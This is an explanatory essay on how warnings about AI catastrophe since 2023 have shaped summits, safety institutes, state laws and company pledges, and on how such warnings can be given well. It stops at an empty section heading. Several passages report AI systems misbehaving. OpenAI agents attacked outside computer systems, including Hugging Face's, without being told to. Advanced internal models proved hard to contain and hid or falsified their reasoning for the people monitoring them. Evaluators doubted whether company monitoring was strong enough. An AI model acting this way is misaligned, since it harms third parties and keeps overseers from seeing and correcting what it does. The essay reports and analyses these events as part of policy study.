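Warnings about AI have so far done more to inform people about the danger than to restrain the companies creating it. Since March 2023, researchers, executives and campaigners have publicly called for a pause in AI development, a ban on superintelligence and, most recently, slower development. Governments have responded with summits, testing institutes and laws that make companies disclose their safety plans. No government has ordered a pause, and no leading company has taken one.

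### The two letters of 2023

In an open letter in late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. Fortune (2023) reported that the first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

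No laboratory stopped in response to the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Musk, who signed it, had registered xAI that same month. The letter had one traceable effect, in Europe. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament negotiating the EU's AI Act replied that parts of the letter were alarmist but that they agreed with its core message. They promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI and called for a world summit. The Act now requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Parliament had already begun work on such rules, so the letter probably did more to strengthen them than to start them.

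Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of the time could not act on their own or deceive anyone very well, so safety researchers would have learned little from the extra months. He may be right about the research, but legislators also needed time, and the first American state law on catastrophic AI risk did not take effect until January 2026.

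The second warning, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023, called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names. People who had refused to pause were probably willing to sign because the sentence contained no demand.

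### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The clearest documented link between a warning and a new institution is in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said publicly that his government was looking at the statement very carefully, and in June he announced a summit on AI safety. In an October speech he quoted the statement, described the risk that humanity might lose control of AI, and announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

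The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration saying that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Japan, Singapore and others followed. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them.

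Governments would have done something about AI in 2023 anyway, because ChatGPT had made it front-page news. Britain announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April, before the extinction statement. But without the warnings, governments would have been unlikely to create institutes that check whether a model could help to build a weapon or escape control. The warnings probably explain what the institutes test more than they explain the decision to spend money on AI.

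That interest later declined. Two major summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test models, but neither has the power to stop a company from releasing one.

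### From company promises to state laws

Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Anthropic had just published the first policy committing a company to stronger safeguards once its models reached certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. The companies set the thresholds for these safeguards themselves and could change them.

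In 2024 California's legislature tried to make such promises binding by passing SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans and a way to shut the models down. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended more transparency, and in September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53.

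SB 53 explicitly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The dates and duties below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

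| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and respect protections for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
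| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

These laws are the most solid result of the warnings, though they are modest. They require a company to publish a framework and follow it, but they set no minimum level of safety for models. A developer could comply fully while training a model it considered quite likely to escape. The Illinois audits may matter most in the long run, because someone outside the company will check whether it did what it said.

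Much other AI law did not come from the extinction warnings, and crediting them with it would greatly overstate their effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, mainly as a product-safety measure. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots followed the suicides of teenagers who had confided in them, and the federal Take It Down Act of the same year deals with sexual images published without consent.

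### The campaign for a ban

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever made it. They want a treaty to stop its development worldwide, enforced by controlling computer chips. Nobody could keep more than eight of the most advanced chips without international monitoring. The book became a bestseller, but no government has adopted its plan.

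A month later the Future of Life Institute organised a broader appeal for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was wide scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people signed at the start, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Future of Life Institute noted that Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety reported that the total later passed 50,000, including five Nobel laureates.

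Neither the book nor the statement stopped any research, but they may have made a ban respectable enough for politicians to propose. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence permanently, which goes further than the statement's conditional ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would also pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would set prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much more modest measures.

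### The warnings of 2026

In 2026 more of the alarm came from people who were building AI. In January Amodei published a long essay on the dangers, summarised in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). He listed authoritarian governments among them and also, though he admitted it was awkward for him to say, AI companies. In the following months trade unions, religious groups and campaigners endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI. By June Amodei was calling the evidence of the risks "undeniable", chiefly because of what his company's Mythos Preview model could do to computer security.

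In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that no company or country was in a position to slow down alone. They asked the American government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

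*Pacing the Frontier* asks for a way to slow AI development but leaves open when it should be used. News reports tended to omit this distinction. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said that the staff had urged the government to slow development. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, was among those who signed later, as the number of signatories rose to 1,386. He cautioned that a badly designed system could make things worse.

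The warning that reached the most people came from Jacob Coxon, a little-known former Anthropic employee who had just left after four months. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave up his shares to say so, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at over 10%, according to *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (Reuters, 2026). Hubinger's estimate is alarming, but it covers a longer period than Coxon's warning and still implies that humanity is more likely to survive than not.

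Four days later Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, with much the same access as employees, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with governments such as China's. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk had signed the 2023 letter but had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown.

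Coxon's post may have affected when Amodei acted, but he gave other reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the company Hugging Face, without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet. He had also signed the July statement, and he borrowed its title for his plan. The accident with OpenAI's agents seems to have done more to change his mind than three years of letters.

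### What Washington did

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to make developers build in a "kill switch", and others wanted a special committee on AI.

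Some of this was already under way. Axios had covered Sanders's push for a ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon wrote anything. Congressional leaders did not hurry. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its speaker planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in mid-September that the chance to pass a law before the elections was essentially gone. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

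President Trump was the larger obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that Congress had no consensus and that Trump opposed regulation. On 10 September he said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. Later that month he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Fear of catastrophe had nonetheless put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

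The warnings did make lawmakers more ambitious. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block a dangerous model, a power that no American state law grants. After the elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, found members of the new Congress eager for strict rules. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and prefers light regulation, pointed out that any law would have to survive a presidential veto.

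### Why nobody has paused

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He hoped that slowing down might give safety researchers an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous. But he would not slow down by more than the American lead over China, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead. Governments made the same calculation about nuclear weapons, and it means that the size of the lead limits how cautious anyone can be. Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of heart in China.

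He also thought that some agreements between companies would need the government's help to be legal. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1998, when it assured companies that sharing information about Y2K would not break antitrust law. This administration has shown little interest in helping. David Sacks, a former Trump official, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the whole effort was a bid for rules that suited them. Sacks has a point about sincerity, since a company can legally slow its own training, and the only thing Anthropic committed to do alone was let evaluators in. But a company that slowed down while its rivals did not would mostly just fall behind, as the July signatories had said.

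There were smaller signs of restraint. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic did go public, but it told Axios that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These steps involved some sacrifice, and none of the companies had taken the 2023 letter even that seriously. But they don't amount to a slowdown, since in late November OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* also found that policymakers outside the United States had mixed reactions to Amodei's essay.

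### What the public thinks

Americans worry about AI much more than they did before the letters. In December 2022, 38% told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. That figure rose to 52% by August 2023 and was still 50% in June 2025. Both letters appeared between the first two polls, but so did heavy news coverage of ChatGPT, and nobody can separate their effects.

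In a poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or wanted none at all, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. A comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about that October's appeal, quotes the poll. The results should be read with some caution because of who commissioned them, and people who tell a pollster that something should be safe may never vote on it.

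Many people may also doubt that AI will become powerful enough to be so dangerous. When Anthropic asked in August 2026 whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, 91% of its staff who answered said yes, compared with 39% of the American public (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). People who doubt that AI will soon match a great scientist have little reason to fear that it will outwit everyone.

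### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the critics' complaint about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read news headlines describing AI as a catastrophic threat, headlines about its immediate harms, or headlines about its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

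In the experiments, people who read headlines warning of AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group was more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks. But the experiments measured only what people said just after reading a few headlines, and critics of the warnings are at least as worried about what journalists cover and what legislators find time for.

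Legislators do seem able to address both present harms and catastrophic risks. On a single day in October 2026, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, one Democrat in Congress proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, and another presented a plan for "catastrophic" risks. The critics' worry is stronger if it is about legislative bargaining rather than public attention. The Senate draft that would let the government block dangerous models would also override state AI laws. If those included laws on discrimination or chatbots, people harmed by AI today would lose legal protections in exchange for protection against a future catastrophe.

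### Warnings from inside the laboratories

Staff at AI companies can see models that nobody outside has used, so their warnings deserve particular attention. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. In tests the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profit first.

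OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Outsiders can't check most of this. The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Still, the account fits what Hubinger and other Anthropic researchers have said under their own names, and neither company denied it.

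METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a more detailed check of Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims of their own was low. In a review published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had shared privately led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

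That kind of reassurance becomes outdated as models improve. Only five weeks after the review came out, Mills's sources described models far more powerful than the public ones. To Anthropic's credit, it showed METR evidence that made the company look worse.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was his job. All three feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI told Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety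 concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages to METR. Either way, colleagues may become more cautious about speaking to evaluators.

Employees of AI companies who warn of danger have some legal protection. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to punish staff who raised concerns. SB 53 now forbids developers in California to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague who can deal with the problem. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to report these dangers internally.

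That list doesn't include journalists, the public or outside evaluators. Coxon, who had worked on training models, probably could not have relied on SB 53 if he had posted his warning while still employed. It's also unclear whether the law would protect someone fired for what they told METR, although other employment laws might. Amodei's plan would put evaluators inside every leading company, where they would depend heavily on what staff were willing to tell them.

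## What the earlier cases imply for how to warn about AI

The earlier cases differed in who wanted the dangerous technology, what people could do about it, and how much an attacker could learn from the warning. The table compares them on five questions.

| Warning | Does anyone want the harm, or gain from the technology? | Can the audience apply a remedy? | Who has to agree? | Can people see the danger in time? | Does the warning help an attacker or start a race? |
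|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Nobody wants the harm, but producers profit | Yes, other sprays and later other gases | A few large producers and most governments | Yes, by measuring the gases and the ozone | No |
| Y2K | No | Yes, known repairs | Almost nobody, since each organisation repairs its own systems | Yes, by setting clocks forward | No |
| A rival's nuclear weapons | Governments want the weapons | Yes, but the easy one is to build more | Nobody to build, every rival to stop | Poorly, through spies and satellites | Yes |
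| Nuclear winter | Nobody wants the winter, but governments want the weapons | Only deep cuts in arsenals | Two superpowers | No, only in models | Hardly |
| Bioterrorism | Some terrorists want the harm | Partly, with medicines and laboratories | One government | Rarely | Yes |
| Mirror life | Almost nobody | Yes, by not building it | Every capable laboratory | Partly, by testing single molecules | Hardly, for now |
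| Software flaws | Criminals gain | Yes, once a patch exists | One company, then its users | Yes, by testing the code | Yes |

The warnings about CFCs and mirror life worked best, and the Y2K warnings at least helped to get critical systems repaired. In all three cases, hardly anyone wanted the harm, the audience could do something about it, and attackers learned nothing from the warnings that they could use soon. The number of people who have to agree seems to matter less than one might expect. Preventing mirror life requires every capable laboratory to hold back, and apparently all of them have so far, because almost nobody has much to gain from a mirror bacterium.

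Whether a warning helps may depend most on whether there is a feasible remedy. Publishing a software flaw helps attackers, but it can still do good if users install the patch. The warning about nuclear winter reached tens of millions of people, but the remedy was to scrap most of the world's nuclear weapons. Individuals couldn't do that themselves, whereas they could help protect the ozone layer by giving up aerosol sprays. A warning can also lead people to the wrong remedy, as with the missile gap, where the obvious response for Americans was to build missiles.

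This evidence is thin. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. Some answers also tend to occur together. For example, if nobody wants the harm, there are no attackers to help, so it is hard to tell which of the two made the difference. Anyone filling in the table already knows how the cases turned out, which may bias their answers, and the mirror-life warning is only two years old, so it is too early to judge. Someone about to give a warning can use the questions as a checklist, but not to estimate how likely the warning is to work.

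### Three dangers from AI

"AI risk" covers several dangers that score very differently on these questions.

| Danger from AI | Does anyone want the harm, or gain from the technology? | Can the audience apply a remedy? | Who has to agree? | Can people see the danger in time? | Does the warning help an attacker or start a race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack | Some people want the harm | Partly, by blocking requests and fixing weak points | One company, if it runs the model itself | Often, by testing the model | Yes, if it includes details |
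| Loss of control | Nobody wants the harm, but companies profit from the technology | Slowing down, at great cost, as there is no agreed technical fix | Every leading developer, and eventually several governments | Uncertain, since some models hide their reasoning | Hardly, unless it advertises how powerful AI is |
| Competition between states | Governments want the technology | Yes, but the easy one is to build faster | Nobody to build, every rival to stop | Poorly | Yes |

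Among the earlier cases, AI misuse is much like a software flaw, and competition between states is much like the missile gap. No case closely matches loss of control. As with mirror life, nobody wants the harm, but the scientists who gave up mirror bacteria lost a research project, while AI companies would be giving up much of their business. CFC producers also had a business to protect, but they could sell substitutes.

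A single message about "the dangers of AI" will therefore suit some of them badly. Details that would help a software company fix a flaw don't belong in a newspaper, but an argument for a treaty has to reach more than a few officials to be useful.

### Arguing in public about loss of control

People who fear that companies will lose control of AI should say so in public. Any effective response would need laws and probably a treaty, and legislators can't respond to a danger they haven't heard of. These warnings give an attacker very little, because knowing that an AI might deceive its makers doesn't help anyone build one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that expert statements since 2023 have led governments to expect more harm from uncontrolled AI and so left more room for cooperation, as in the Bletchley declaration. That seems right about what governments will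 sign, but they have been much slower to restrain anyone.

One objection is that the public has no effective way to act on its fear. Shoppers could boycott aerosols, but a boycott of chatbots would hardly stop a company from training a dangerous model for its own use. People who warn about AI can partly answer this by asking for specific measures, such as outside audits or a legal power to block a dangerous model.

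Another objection is that some of those warning about AI have a financial interest in it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that the laboratories have warned for years about a business that has become enormously lucrative. It quotes a New York legislator's complaint that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. This is a good reason to check a company's lobbying before believing its warnings, but not to ignore academics who have nothing to sell.

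If the chance of an AI catastrophe is even a few per cent, the public has a strong interest in hearing about it. Some critics want the subject dropped altogether. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the line "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" from an editorial in *Nature*. But the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give little sign that talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms.

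### Telling the people who can fix it

Developers and testers should use coordinated disclosure when they find a specific way to misuse a model. If testers find that a model can guide an amateur past a difficult step in making a pathogen, the developer needs to know the exact questions and answers. Other developers need enough detail to test their own models, and the companies that sell the materials may need to know what to watch for. The public needs to know that testers found a serious problem, who is dealing with it and whether the law should require such tests, but not which step the model helped with.

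This arrangement might also help with a problem between competitors. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model, started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair their systems, and handled details of the unpatched flaws through coordinated disclosure. But competitors also learned that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws, and the announcement included summaries of its benchmark results. Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

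Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, treats this as a game between two laboratories. One has proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. Defenders who hear it take precautions. The rival believes the warning too, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so it may also conclude that the other laboratory has made progress worth chasing. The rival speeds up if:

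**m × G + (1 − m) × g > c + h**

Here m is the probability the rival assigns to the warner being advanced. G is what the rival gains by hurrying if the warner is advanced, and g is what it gains if the warner is not. The cost of hurrying is c, and h is the extra risk of hurrying now that the hazard is confirmed. In Ding's numerical example, G is 10, g is 0, and c and h are 3 each, so the rival hurries if m is above 60%.

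In the same example, 70% of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories. If laboratories had to publish all of these findings, the rival would always speed up. But when warnings are voluntary, an advanced laboratory stays silent more often because it loses most from being chased. A voluntary warning is therefore weaker evidence of a breakthrough, so the rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. Public warnings then lower the chance of an accident by only 0.024 percentage points, from 3.6%.

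Ding then lets laboratories report privately to defenders, which protects somewhat fewer people than a public warning. Some advanced laboratories choose this option, and the rival now speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Accident risk falls by 0.16 points, more than six times as much as without the private option. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a private channel could also make public warnings safer.

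Another of Ding's results bears on the complaint that warnings of doom are advertising. A laboratory whose only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too will stay silent if it expects its rival's reaction to do more harm than the precautions do good. Its voluntary warnings therefore reduce the risk on average, provided it judges the effects correctly. If there is a large outside reward for warning, this reduction is no longer guaranteed, because the laboratory may gain from a warning that makes an accident more likely. Publicity can be such a reward, so the complaint is stronger against companies than against most academics.

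Ding found no public record that could settle whether the April announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. But rivals do respond to news of progress. OpenAI has reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of someone else's breakthrough. A company that issues a safety warning could at least leave out the benchmark scores, so that it doesn't also announce its progress to rivals.

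The main objection to private disclosure is that outsiders must rely on the company's word. When scientists withheld the genetic sequence of botulinum "type H", the secrecy probably delayed the discovery that an existing antitoxin worked. A company might also hide an embarrassing finding for years. A publication deadline reduces that danger, and so does an independent evaluator who sees the evidence from the start. Neither helps much once a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are on thousands of computers. The developer can't recall the model, so a warning is useful only to people who can protect whatever it might attack.

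### Claims that a rival is ahead

A warning that another country is winning needs the most care, because the easiest response is to build faster. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the race with China is not really a race and not worth running. They may be too confident that it isn't a race, since the American and Chinese governments do compete over chips and models. But American officials have used the idea of a race to justify removing safety rules, so anyone who repeats it ought to have good evidence.

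Telling racers about the danger may not slow them either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that some people expect will frighten governments into cooperating. In the model, the disaster does little by itself, because the loser of the race still gets almost nothing. It can speed up the race if each side trusts its own project more than its rival's, and OpenAI's founders reasoned much this way about DeepMind. The disaster helps only if governments respond by changing what the racers stand to gain or lose, for example by making them liable for the damage.

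Accurate information about a rival can also do harm. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, summarises a model of two firms that must both stop to avoid disaster. If they trust each other very little, they never stop. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or never stop. At that level of trust, modestly better monitoring can make matters worse, because each firm loses little by waiting until it has seen the other stop. Monitoring has to be fast enough to catch a firm cheating before it benefits from doing so.

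Warnings that a rival is ahead are sometimes correct, and a government that hears only reassurance may be caught unprepared. But the missile gap, in which forecasts went far beyond the evidence, suggests some precautions. A better warning separates what observers have seen from what they expect, includes the lowest serious estimate as well as the highest, and identifies who would profit from the response. A warning about AI, for example, would distinguish a Chinese model that exists from a secret project that someone infers only from China's incentives to have one.

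### When rivals think a warning is a trick

Ding assumes that the rival believes the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, assumes that the rival may not. Two competing laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger in their own models. Each decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that hears its rival warn of imminent danger may suspect the rival of exaggerating to slow it down.

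The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap", in which each laboratory fears losing its place in the race and so sets too high a threshold of risk for acting, with the result that even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. Its second result is that a laboratory which shares only its most alarming evidence can undermine trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

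This is a theoretical result about two simplified laboratories, so it doesn't show how often real companies dismiss each other's warnings. But it describes reactions like Altman's remark about Anthropic and David Sacks's suspicion that the call for slower development was a bid for favourable rules.

Together the two models imply that a rival may dismiss a company's warning if it comes without proof, and may believe it and speed up if the proof is good. An outside evaluator with access to both companies could ease the problem by confirming that the danger is real without revealing how far ahead either company is. The evaluator would also have to report reassuring results, because otherwise a rival could reasonably assume that it was seeing only the frightening ones.

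### GPT-2 and crying wolf

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version at first, saying it was worried about misuse such as fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The podcast Virtual Intelligence traces the industry's habit of advertising its models as dangers to February 2019, when OpenAI "declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release". OpenAI itself described the decision more mildly, as an experiment, and was worried about spam and impersonation, not catastrophe. The precaution also required only a nine-month delay. But people tend to remember the headline, and GPT-2 looks weak beside any current chatbot, so the episode has become a standard example of AI companies raising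 false alarms.

The accusation has since widened to AI safety advocates in general. Kevin Roose, the *New York Times* journalist, told a panel that people were starting to discount the predictions because AI systems keep coming out and the world hasn't ended. The advocates reply that they seldom predicted it would end by now. Neither of the 2023 open letters gave a date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, a range that runs to 2043. Advocates can also ask for a rule without predicting disaster if it isn't adopted.

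The advocates are mostly right about the record, but readers can easily mistake a proposed rule for a prediction. In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict requirements for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations. Companies had already released models above that level, and no disaster had followed. Readers who noticed this could understandably have taken the proposal for a false alarm, even though it made no prediction.

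Weak evidence can do similar damage. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with earlier attempts to teach apes language. It rejects the argument that researchers should accept any sign of scheming because the stakes are so high, and warns that the whole field suffers if some safety research isn't credible. That is sound advice for a scientific paper, but a company deciding whether to switch off a suspicious model should probably accept weaker evidence, because a needless shutdown does far less harm than a missed danger.

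*The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how alarms can lose their effect even when nobody exaggerates. The first signs of dangerous behaviour appear in systems too weak to pose a threat, so researchers get used to them. A later sign, in a system that could do real harm, may then seem unremarkable.

### Probabilities, conditions and dates

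Stating a probability helps an honest warner stay credible if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Suppose a listener finds two people equally believable, a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe within ten years at 10% and a sceptic who puts it at 1%. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall only from 50% to 48%. If the forecaster had said 90%, it should fall to 9%.

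Critics also find such warnings hard to test. A forecast of 10% is almost impossible to refute by waiting, and if the catastrophe does happen, there may be no survivors to assess the forecast. The forecaster can help by adding predictions that can be checked sooner. Someone who expects AI to escape control by 2035 presumably expects certain developments by 2028, such as models that can copy themselves to outside computers without permission. If models still can't do this in 2028, the forecaster should lower the estimate and announce the change as prominently as the original warning.

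Ross Anderson did something like this with Y2K, when he gave a probability of serious disruption and later published the reassuring results of his university's checks. His account has proved more accurate than most.

The conditions attached to a forecast matter as much as its numbers. Peter de Jager described what would happen if nobody repaired any computers, but many people remembered this as an unconditional forecast. A warner can make this misunderstanding less likely by giving two estimates, one assuming nobody acts and one assuming people take the recommended action. The difference between them shows how much the warner expects the action to help. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the second estimate will already be on record.

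Probabilities can make a guess look like a measurement. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is a considered opinion, and another well-informed researcher could say 1% or 50% without making an obvious mistake. His figure is still more useful than saying that AI "could" kill everyone, which is compatible with almost any level of risk.

### Does frightening people work?

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. The most comprehensive review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This means that about 61% of the people who received such a message ended up above the comparison group's average, compared with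 50% if the messages had no effect.

Frightening messages worked better when they assured people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help. They also worked better when people had to act only once, as with a vaccination, rather than repeatedly, as with exercise. Messages without such assurance had weaker effects but did not backfire, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some researchers still disagree, arguing that fear makes people defensive and that such messages work only in rare cases.

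The health studies give some reason to expect a frightening message about AI to have an effect, but a smaller one unless it comes with something that people believe will help. Such a remedy is harder to offer for AI than for smoking, because a smoker can quit but no individual can make a superintelligence safe.

### Experiments with messages about AI

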